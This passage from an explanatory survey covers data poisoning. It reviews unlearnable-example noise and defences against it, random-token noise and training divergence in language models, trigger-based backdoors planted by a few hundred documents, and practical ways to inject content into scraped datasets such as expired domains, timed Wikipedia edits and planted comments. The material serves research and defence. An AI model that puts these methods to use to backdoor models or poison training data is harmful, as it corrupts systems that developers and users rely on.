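In *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), Fu and colleagues tried to overcome adversarial training by computing noise that keeps the loss low even after adversarial training perturbs the images. When Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested this noise with perturbations of up to 4/255, it held accuracy to 34.45%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and reached 87.07%. Perturbations limited to 4/255 are too small to turn a poisoned image back into the clean one, which probably explains most of the difference.

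The argument also doesn't cover noise that is large in a few places. Wu and colleagues' one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image by any amount, at the same position for every image in a class. Adversarial training on the altered images reached only 11.77% test accuracy.

### Compression, projection and restoration

Cheaper methods try to remove the noise before training. Liu and colleagues convert the images to greyscale and compress them heavily as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. Huang, Styborski and colleagues compared this with adversarial training, and with pre-training a network without labels before fitting a final layer. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

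| Noise | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (4/255) | Greyscale and JPEG | Pre-training without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 89.57% | 82.40% | 90.55% |
| Error-minimising | 32.53% | 89.31% | 82.12% | 88.45% |
| Robust error-minimising | 18.91% | 34.45% | 80.04% | 86.70% |
| Error-maximising | 12.45% | 85.67% | 81.10% | 75.77% |
| Autoregressive | 10.95% | 72.94% | 82.83% | 86.86% |
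| Class-wise blur | 21.89% | 48.58% | 21.94% | 66.58% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 32.21% | 29.42% | 43.24% |

Converting the images to greyscale and compressing them removed nearly all the effect of the first four kinds of noise. The remaining loss in accuracy comes from the reduced image quality, since clean images processed the same way gave only 82.40% accuracy.

Models trained on data with error-minimising noise reached 20% accuracy in the method's original tests, 25% in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and 33% here. Because results for the same method vary this much between studies, differences of a few points between methods mean little.

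To remove class-wise noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on the altered images so that it would learn the shortcut. This gave ten weight vectors, one per class, that closely resembled the noise. They then subtracted each image's component along those ten directions. When ResNet-18 was trained on the resulting images, its accuracy rose from 10.03% to 90.37% for class-wise random noise and from 15.35% to 87.94% for the one-pixel shortcut. The method also worked on neural tangent noise (82.21%) but failed on error-maximising and autoregressive noise, where accuracy stayed below 15%.

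Dolatabadi and colleagues restored altered images with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn random noise into pictures. They added enough random noise to each image to mask the perturbation, then used the generator to remove both. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, this defeated the error-minimising, error-maximising and neural tangent methods. It also did better than common training techniques such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. In Huang, Ma and colleagues' own test, Mixup raised accuracy to 58.51% on sample-wise error-minimising noise but only to 17.63% on class-wise noise.

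### Imperfect restoration

The last two rows of the table show noise that compression does not remove. Class-wise blur, by Sadasivan and colleagues, applies the same random filter to every image in a class, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The network learns to recognise the blur. Because blur affects the whole structure of a picture, it remains after compression and cropping, but people can see it too.

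Huang, Styborski and colleagues tried to remove the visible damage while keeping the signature. After blurring a class, they fit a second filter to predict each original pixel from the blurred patch around it, minimizing squared error. This filter partly restores the images' sharpness, and the remaining errors form a pattern that differs from class to class. The resulting images scored 0.775 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original, compared with 0.561 for blur alone.

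None of the countermeasures tested brought accuracy above 43.24% on CIFAR-10 or 22.10% on 100 classes of ImageNet. However, the adversarial training used the smaller limit of 4/255, and the tests did not include diffusion restoration or the projection method. Like the others, this protection needs nearly all the images to be altered. When a fifth were left clean, accuracy was 85.70%.

### Neural tangent attacks re-examined

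Hapuarachchi and Xiong compared eight kinds of noise on a ResNet-50 that was already pre-trained, as most networks in practical use are. Neural tangent noise left it with 55.32% accuracy. Five methods did more damage, and the most damaging were error-minimising noise (30.76%) and the one-pixel shortcut (32.21%). Error-maximising noise, the strongest method in Fowl and colleagues' experiments, was the weakest here (76.56%).

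All these accuracies are well above the 10% expected from random guessing, perhaps because a pre-trained network already has useful features and does not need to learn them from the altered images. The reversal casts doubt on any general ranking of the methods.

Another network, trained adversarially on data with neural tangent noise, reached 83.41% accuracy, close to the 85% typical with clean data. The noise is also slow to compute. In a test cited by Hapuarachchi and Xiong, it took 5.2 hours, compared with half an hour for error-maximising noise. They still consider it worth developing because designing it doesn't require guessing which network the trainer will use.

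### Protection or a false sense of security?

The strongest evidence that altering photos can protect people comes from face recognition. Huang, Ma and colleagues altered all the training photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. The trained model recognised those 50 in only 16% of new, unaltered photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two photos showed the same person, even for the 50, because it had learned to compare faces from the other people's photos.

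*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that such tools give "a false sense of security". People have to choose their noise before they publish a photo and cannot change it once someone has copied the file. The company training the model can then wait for better methods. Some people may also post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

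Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey, two public tools that alter photos to prevent facial recognition, on photos of 530 celebrities. A standard model had error rates of 55–77% for protected people and 8% for others. The researchers then ran the tools on other people's photos and trained the model to treat the original and altered versions alike, which made protected people as easy to recognise as anyone else. A separate detector found altered photos with 99.8% precision and missed 0.2% of them.

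Someone training a face-recognition system could also defeat these tools by waiting for newer models. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, completely defeated the model it targeted but failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model published a month earlier. LowKey failed against a version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model, adapted to faces. Updating Fawkes did not protect old photos. When half of a person's pictures carried the original Fawkes noise and half carried the new noise, the targeted model's error rate was only 6%.

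Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not test error-minimising noise, but their argument about timing applies equally to it, and greyscale conversion and JPEG compression now undo the noise almost completely. The argument is strongest for faces, which change slowly enough for a photo to remain useful for a decade or more. It is weaker for a social media company that wants to keep competitors from profiting from its users' pictures, a use that Fowl and colleagues had in mind. Such a company may benefit enough from delaying a competitor by a year, or from forcing it to accept the cost and lower accuracy of adversarial training.

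## What does random text do to a language model?

Random text in the training data has little effect on how well a small language model predicts normal text. In larger models it can occasionally make training fail. Fluent text with bad content can do more damage than gibberish.

### Next-word prediction as classification

A language model learns by guessing how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that comes next. This is the same task as classifying digits, except that there are 50,000 classes instead of ten and the labels come from the text itself.

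A false statement works like a wrong label. A web page that continues "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" lowers the probability of "Paris" in the same context in which other pages raise it. Gibberish is different because its context is gibberish too. After a few dozen garbled characters, a model can detect that the text isn't normal and spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. It doesn't have to change its prediction for the capital of France. Similarly, adding pictures of white noise did not noticeably affect how Rolnick and colleagues' network classified photographs.

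### GPT-2 with up to 20% noise

Ru and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, which contains about 8 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. One model saw only clean text. For three others, they added random tokens until the share of noise in the data (λ) was 1%, 5% or 20%. They drew these tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, except for about 100 that they drew more often, as in the garbled web pages they had looked at.

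On clean validation text, 5% noise raised the loss by only about 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. Training never collapsed, and the loss kept falling throughout. Some of the increase came from the noisy models seeing less clean text in the same 300,000 training steps. The gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models that had seen equal amounts of clean text. They also trained a 774-million-weight GPT-2 with 5% noise, and after 100,000 steps its loss was 2.83, versus 2.82 without noise. On scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, the noisy models predicted better than the clean one, and nobody has explained why.

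Ru and colleagues also report that noise lowered accuracy on later tasks by 1.5%. This result came from the fifth model, which had 5% noise of a different kind from the random tokens described so far. Its noise tokens followed a bell curve around the middle of the numbered vocabulary, so nearly all of them came from about 2,000 neighbouring entries. The table shows average accuracy on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For these tasks, Ru and colleagues froze the language model and trained a small classifier on its features.

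| Noise in the training text | Single-layer classifier | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% bell curve | 69.78% | 71.08% |

The models trained with ordinary random noise hardly differ from the clean one. Even the model trained with bell-curve noise did worse only with a single-layer classifier, and its largest drop was on one task, grading film reviews on a five-point scale. Each kind of noise was tested in only one training run, so this is weak evidence that noise harms later tasks.

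Subramanyam and Chen (2025) also found that models tolerated moderate corruption. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, they added several levels of noise to the training data of translation and language models, and the loss rose predictably as data quality fell. But in experiments by Halder and colleagues, the damage changed with model size and training time.

### Why the loss hardly rises

Ru and colleagues explain their result with a calculation. They assume that normal text and noise never share a context, so a model can in principle treat them separately. Write p_c for the typical probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct next token in normal text, and p_n for the same probability in noise. Now suppose that fitting the noise better would lower the first to p_c − δ and raise the second to p_n + δ/k. The number k is the price of fitting the noise, in probability lost on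 normal text. For a small δ, the loss on the mixed data changes by

(1 − λ)δ/p_c − λδ/(k p_n).

The first term is the cost on normal text, and the second is the gain on noise. The gain is larger only if

ε > k p_n/p_c,

because λ/(1 − λ) equals the poison ratio ε. Below this ratio, the noise doesn't change which weights are best.

A rough calculation shows why the noise in these experiments did so little. A loss of 2.9 on normal text, which is typical for models of this size, corresponds to p_c ≈ 0.055. Guessing evenly among 50,256 tokens gives p_n ≈ 0.00002. With these values, the noise is harmless if k is above about 145 for λ = 5%, or above about 690 for λ = 20%. For random tokens, k should be very large, because no model can predict them much better than by guessing evenly, no matter how much worse it gets at predicting normal text. In the experiments, the loss on the noise fell very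 slowly during training.

The calculation also implies that noise should raise the loss less when it is easier to predict, because p_n is then higher. As expected, the model trained with bell-curve noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5% ordinary random noise. But it did worst on later tasks when a single-layer classifier was used, so a lower loss on clean text doesn't always go with better results on later tasks.

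This argument concerns only the best possible weights for the mixed data. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the path gradient descent takes to reach those weights.

### When training diverges

Noise may also make a training run diverge, which can waste a lot of expensive computing. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise causes divergence. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights on a clean part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4, with random tokens mixed in. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

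Whether a run diverges depends heavily on chance. In one example, four runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model used training data with the same 15% noise and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, yet two diverged. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated every experiment with 20 seeds. No run on clean data with the same settings diverged, so the noise must have caused the divergence.

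They first varied the kind of noise, using a 540-million-weight model and λ = 55%. Noise with very few different tokens was the most damaging. Training diverged more often when they drew the noise from only five tokens than when they drew it from the whole vocabulary of 200,000. The choice of those five tokens made almost no difference, even though some sets never occurred in the clean data and others were extremely common. Real noise often has a small vocabulary too. For example, a hash code that identifies a file is a long string of digits and letters.

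One possible reason is that random errors cancel out only when they are varied. Each of 200,000 different noise tokens shifts the weights in its own direction, but when there are only five, each appears hundreds of millions of times during training, so their effects may add up like those of a computed poison. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that inserting noise tokens between the words of a document caused more divergence than overwriting existing tokens, although insertion preserves the whole text. In a 1,000-token document with λ = 55%, insertion keeps all 1,000 tokens and adds about 1,222 noise tokens, while overwriting replaces about 550 and leaves 450. For image classifiers, by contrast, losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones, but that comparison measured accuracy after training, not divergence.

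The remaining experiments used the most damaging combination, inserted noise drawn from five tokens. More noise led to more divergence at every model size, and larger models diverged more often than smaller ones. Widening a ten-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion weights had a limited effect, but adding layers made training much less stable. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5% noise.

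Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active weights.

Even in the runs that remained stable, training on more noise led to higher loss on normal tokens, and clean data gave the lowest loss.

### A warning sign in the attention scores

Divergence can have causes other than bad data, most often a learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) that is too high. Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to tell these two causes apart, because the cause determines whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

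They found it in attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each earlier token should affect the current one. For each pair of positions, the model computes a score, or attention logit,

z = (q · k)/√d,

where q (the query) is a list of d numbers computed from the current token, and k (the key) is a similar list from the earlier one. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It uses exponentials, so a token with a score 10 points higher than another's gets about 22,000 times its weight. If the scores grow very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and training becomes unstable.

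Zhang and colleagues measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000, when the earliest divergence occurred. Training on noisy data diverged in settings where this logit was above about 1,800. On clean data with a high learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000, which none of the noisy runs of the 540-million-parameter model reached. Noisy data is therefore the likely cause if a run diverges after its largest logit has passed 1,800 but not 4,000. Both thresholds held for several model sizes.

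The limits are less useful for predicting whether a particular run will fail, because they apply to a group of 20 runs. If the number is above the limit, at least one of the runs diverges, but others may be fine. The limits also depend on when the measurement takes place. In an earlier study, Wortsman and colleagues found a limit of about 10,000 for high learning rates at step 2,000, so developers would have to work out their own.

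A small change to the model, called QK-layernorm, prevents the problem. It rescales the queries and keys before the model multiplies them, which keeps the scores from growing so large. With 70% noise, all 20 runs of the 540-million-weight model diverged without QK-layernorm, and none diverged with it. Some recent open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, use QK-layernorm, so they should be much less prone to this failure.

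### Why do the two sets of results differ?

Ru and colleagues saw no divergence with up to 20% noise, while Zhang and colleagues saw divergence with 5%. Their experiments differed in many ways.

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise tokens | Mostly the whole vocabulary | As few as five tokens |
| Position of the noise | One block after the clean text | Between the words of each document |
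| Noise share λ | 1–20% | 5–70% |
| Layers | 12 in the main experiments | 5–35 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0185, adjusted for model width |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Runs per setting | 1 | 20 |

The kind of noise explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues showed directly that a small noise vocabulary makes training less stable, and they give this as the main reason Ru and colleagues found so little effect. The position of the noise probably matters too. When noise is inserted into normal text, the model has to predict normal words from a passage full of noise, which breaks the assumption that noise and normal text have separate contexts.

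The rest of the difference comes from the amount of noise, the depth of the models and the number of runs, so the two sets of results are compatible. In one series of tests, Zhang and colleagues' ten-layer model never diverged with 30% noise, even of the most damaging kind, so we would expect Ru and colleagues' 12-layer models to be stable with 20% of a milder kind. Their larger model is a closer match, as the standard GPT-2 of that size has 36 layers. But they trained only one such model with noise, and if the risk of divergence was 15%, that run had an 85% chance of being stable.

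The training settings may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues used a method that lowers the learning rate for wider models. In its usual form, this method would give most weights in a 1,024-wide model a rate of about 0.0046, nearly eight times the rate Ru and colleagues used. When comparing noise types and model sizes, Zhang and colleagues also stopped training after about 5 billion tokens of a schedule designed for 15 trillion, so the rate stayed near its peak after the warm-up. Their weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and helps keep training stable, was a thousand times weaker than Ru and colleagues'.

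These settings were not extreme, since clean runs of the 540-million-weight model remained stable with a peak learning rate as high as 0.03. The noise seems to have used up a safety margin that was already fairly small. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the learning rate and weight decay together with the noise, so it is unknown how much margin would remain with a lower rate and stronger decay. The 15% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for a developer who uses more cautious settings or QK-layernorm. The missing QK-layernorm doesn't explain the disagreement, though, because the standard GPT-2 design lacks it too.

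### A synthetic warm-up

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, made models more tolerant of noise by briefly training them on artificial sequences before pre-training. They generated the sequences with 1,000 small, untrained recurrent neural networks with random weights. A recurrent network produces one token at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. The output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on the ones before it, so it contains a pattern that a model can learn.

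After this warm-up, Guo and colleagues trained the model on web text in which they had replaced some of the sequences with random tokens. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-weight model given a warm-up of 65 million tokens matched the final loss of ordinary training with 49% fewer tokens in the main stage, or about 45% fewer in total, counting the warm-up.

The next table shows the 1-billion-weight model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words. Guo and colleagues compared their method with two warm-ups, one on extra web text and one on sequences of matching brackets.

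| Noise λ | No warm-up | Extra web text | Matching brackets | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 113.7 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| 5% | 130.0 | 111.6 | 91.4 | 83.1 |
| 10% | 141.8 | 122.4 | 95.7 | 86.6 |
| 15% | 159.7 | 159.9 | 107.4 | 94.2 |

The warm-up lowered perplexity by 33% on clean data and by 41% with 15% noise, so it seems mainly to help the model learn faster, with a somewhat larger benefit when the data are noisy. The training runs were also very short, with about 1.6 billion tokens in the main stage, compared with the 20 billion given by a common rule of thumb for a model of this size. The benefit might shrink in a full-length run, although a smaller model kept its advantage when Guo and colleagues doubled its training.

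The damage without a warm-up looks much larger here than in Ru and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the noise here replaced normal text in a short run, while Ru and colleagues added noise and trained for about 25 passes through their data.

The warm-up works only if the sequences have long-range patterns. Completely random tokens had almost no effect on a model with 160 million weights. The same was true of sequences that matched the networks' output only in how often single tokens, pairs and triples occurred. The warm-up also helped little when the sequences came from one or ten networks instead of 1,000, perhaps because the model learned the peculiarities of those networks.

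Guo and colleagues traced the effect to attention. Without a warm-up, the share of corrupted tokens' attention that went to other corrupted tokens grew during training. With a warm-up, this share started higher but was below that of the other models within 2,000 steps. They conclude that ordinary training wastes effort on modelling the noise. However, a model needs to attend to gibberish to some extent to recognise it, so this measure alone doesn't show how much of the attention is harmful.

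### 250 documents and a trigger

A much smaller amount of gibberish can have a strong effect if it teaches the model a backdoor. The best-known result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

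Each of these documents began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 such documents scattered through the data, then had the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger at the end. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200. An increase of 50 already means the text is noticeably garbled.

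The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor, and the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger, so the result does not mean that 250 junk pages can ruin a language model. An attacker would need about eight million documents of the same length to make noise 5% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. In Ru and colleagues' small models, that share of noise raised the loss by only 0.2%.

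The two results have a plausible common explanation. A model can learn what follows gibberish without changing how it continues normal text, so random noise does little general harm. It can learn what follows a trigger in the same way, and because clean documents don't contain the trigger, training on more of them does little to weaken the backdoor. In an indiscriminate attack, the bad examples conflict with clean ones in the same contexts, so their share of the data matters.

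Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the full process that turns a language model into a chatbot.

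Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on poisoned examples meant to make them answer in German when a prompt contains the name Michael. In one experiment, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, never did this after training on the poisoned examples alone, but did it 98.7% of the time when the training data also contained a large amount of clean text. Longer training did not explain the difference in a similar test with another model. With 100,000 training examples, Gemma did learn the backdoor without clean data, and in one run it answered in German 74.0% of the time. Still, testing suspicious data on its own could miss a backdoor.

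### Junk posts and false facts

Text that reads like normal language can do more general harm than gibberish, because a model cannot easily separate it from the rest of its data. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four finished models on Twitter posts. They defined junk in two ways. The first, based on popularity and length, counted short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies as junk and used long posts with none as the control. The second, based on content, counted posts that a language model judged sensational or superficial.

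Each test used only 1.22 million tokens of training data. Xing and colleagues then gave every model the same short training in following instructions. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, answered school science questions step by step and found information in long texts.

| Junk share | Science, junk by popularity | Long texts, junk by popularity | Science, junk by content |
|---|---|---|---|
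| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| No Twitter training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 |

When the model trained only on popular, short posts, its science score fell 15 points below the control. Its score on one of the long-text tasks, finding the most common words in a list, fell from 83.7 to 52.3. But junk did almost no damage when it made up a fifth of the training data. When Xing and colleagues selected junk by content instead, replacing a fifth of it with better posts restored the science score completely. Similarly, a small amount of clean data removes most of the harm from unlearnable examples.

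The most common mistake was to answer without any reasoning. The model may have been partly imitating the style of the many very short texts it had just been trained on. But length does not explain all the damage, since selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, while selecting by length alone lowered it by 10.0. Even after further training on up to 50,000 instruction examples or 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions.

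Xing and colleagues call this a pilot study, and it is weak evidence about the effect of junk in a normal training set. The models were trained on the posts immediately before instruction training, while a developer who trains from scratch mixes such posts with trillions of other tokens. Even the control posts lowered the science score by five points, so part of the damage comes from continuing to train on tweets of any kind.

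False facts are the closest equivalent to wrong labels. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports that training on them lowered the accuracy of all eight models by 3.3 to 26.4 points in a game that required facts such as the capitals of countries. Gemma-2-9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the false answer from the training data only 10.3 points more often, so most of the drop came from other mistakes. A model that has learned both the true capital and a false one can choose a third answer that matches neither.

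Attackers who want to harm language models have reason to prefer normal-looking text with defects to gibberish. The output of Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately poisoned training data, reads like normal prose and code, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found defects in 68% of a sample.

### Faulty code

Language models pick up errors from real data such as public code, which contains many bugs and often their later corrections. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2025) tested models on completing code in which programmers had once made mistakes. The models were about as likely to write a bug as to write correct code, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the programmers' original bugs.

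According to *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models reproduced bugs most often when their training data contained the faulty version but not the corrected one. Exposure to only the faulty version hurt performance much more than exposure to only the corrected version helped. The models also tended to write the faulty version even when one measure of their probabilities favoured the correct one.

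Less serious flaws seem to matter less. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) found quality problems in about 5% of the functions in public code datasets. Cleaning the data before fine-tuning made no major difference to how well a model wrote code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the subject and concluded that researchers still need controlled experiments to trace faults in generated code to particular faults in the training data.

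Code that someone has altered on purpose can be much more harmful. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a method for owners who want to stop others from training on their code. It changes programs so that they still work but make bad training data. With only 1% of the data altered, fine-tuning StarCoderBase-1b, a small code model, barely improved the model. The altered code cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning but did not make the model worse than it was before. Earlier methods had little effect unless they altered all the data, and sometimes they improved the model.

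## How does bad data get into a scraped dataset?

Most poisoning research assumes that an attacker can get bad data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could do this and found that controlling a very small share of a large dataset was cheap and easy.

### From web page to training data

A web page goes through several stages before a language model trains on it:

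1. **Collection.** A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the page.
2. **Extraction.** Software strips out menus and other standard page elements and keeps the main text.
3. **Filtering.** Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A classifier then removes pages in the wrong language, and another removes those that look low in quality.
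4. **Deduplication.** The developer removes copies of the same page.
5. **Training.** The model learns from whatever is left.

Outsiders can add content only at the first stage, because the developer controls the others. Anyone can publish a page and wait for a crawler to collect it. They can also change other people's pages, for example by editing a wiki or posting a comment.

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of crawling the web themselves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Maintainers of large image datasets usually publish only a list of links, so every developer who uses the dataset has to collect the images again, which gives outsiders another chance to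 interfere.

### Datasets published as lists of links

LAION-400M is a list of about 408 million image addresses, each with a caption. It leaves out the images themselves because publishing them would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. The captions are fixed, but the image at an address can change at any time. Carlini and colleagues use the name "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this, because the developer downloads something different from what the maintainer saw.

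When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and gain control of the site's addresses. In 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, a similar list. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset for $60 a year, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Even new datasets have this weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released.

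To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They responded to each request with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if the same computer requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

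They found no sign that anyone had used this attack on LAION-400M or on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), an older list of 3.3 million images. In CC3M, a domain trader had bought one domain and was returning an advertisement in place of every picture. A developer who downloaded the dataset would have received advertisements with unrelated captions, even though nobody had intended to poison it.

Carlini and colleagues also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. The experiment tested a targeted attack and did not measure general accuracy.

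### Snapshots of editable sites

Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but editors often undo the damage within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so training sets use the snapshots it publishes regularly. If a bad edit is present when an article is copied for a snapshot, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live article a moment later.

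Wikipedia's snapshots follow a regular schedule, so an outsider can estimate when an article will be copied and edit it just before. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They estimated from past edits and snapshots, without editing anything themselves, that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on vandals' IP addresses. They consider an attack on that scale unlikely in practice.

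Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to poison because their snapshots take less time to make and are easier to predict. Of 35 non-English Wikipedias examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so a bad article makes up a larger part of the training text.

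### What the maintainers changed

When a dataset is a list of links, the proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes each image's fingerprint, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. Before the study, only two small face datasets included fingerprints, and nearly all the programs for downloading those datasets ignored them. Six larger datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, have since added fingerprints. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no fingerprints.

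The check can discard a lot of good data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were exactly the same file. Many of the others had probably been resized or saved in a new format. A developer who requires an exact match loses 62% of the available images. A fingerprint that allows small changes would keep the resized images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

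Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues suggested two fixes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Or it could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Neither fix works for general web crawls, because nobody reviews the whole web and there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

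### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues studied how an outsider could reach the rest of the web by posting comments on ordinary pages, as propagandists do on social media. Their analysis, HalfLife, estimates the probability that text an outsider tries to add to a random crawled page ends up in the training data.

They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments on those pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction and filtering software. The last column shows their results applied to a million pages.

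| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules (length, repetition, symbols) | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall probability is about 0.13%. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because a short comment doesn't make one page a copy of another.

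Whether a page passes the filters seems to depend on the page as a whole and very little on the comment. After extraction, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant. Rewriting the planted comments with a language model after each round of filtering didn't noticeably improve their survival.

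The real probability could be lower, since some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted comments without an account. Other developers may also use stricter filters than Dolma 3.

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements were not a workable way for an attacker to add text to a scraped dataset. They found over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages but no text advertisements, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they used a crawler that runs scripts, they found no advertiser's text in the page.

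Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Rewriting removes gibberish far more reliably than it removes false claims. Only 1.2% of planted passages that paired a trigger with random characters survived, compared with 65.3% of fluent claims that one company was better than another. An attacker who wants to do general damage therefore has another reason to avoid obvious noise.

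Graf and colleagues argue that languages with little text online are the most exposed, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the total. This is plausible and fits the Wikipedia estimates, but their tests kept only English pages. WordPress, a popular system for running blogs and websites, accounted for 85% of the pages with comment systems. Models with openly published data recipes may also be easier targets, because an attacker can test text on the same filters.

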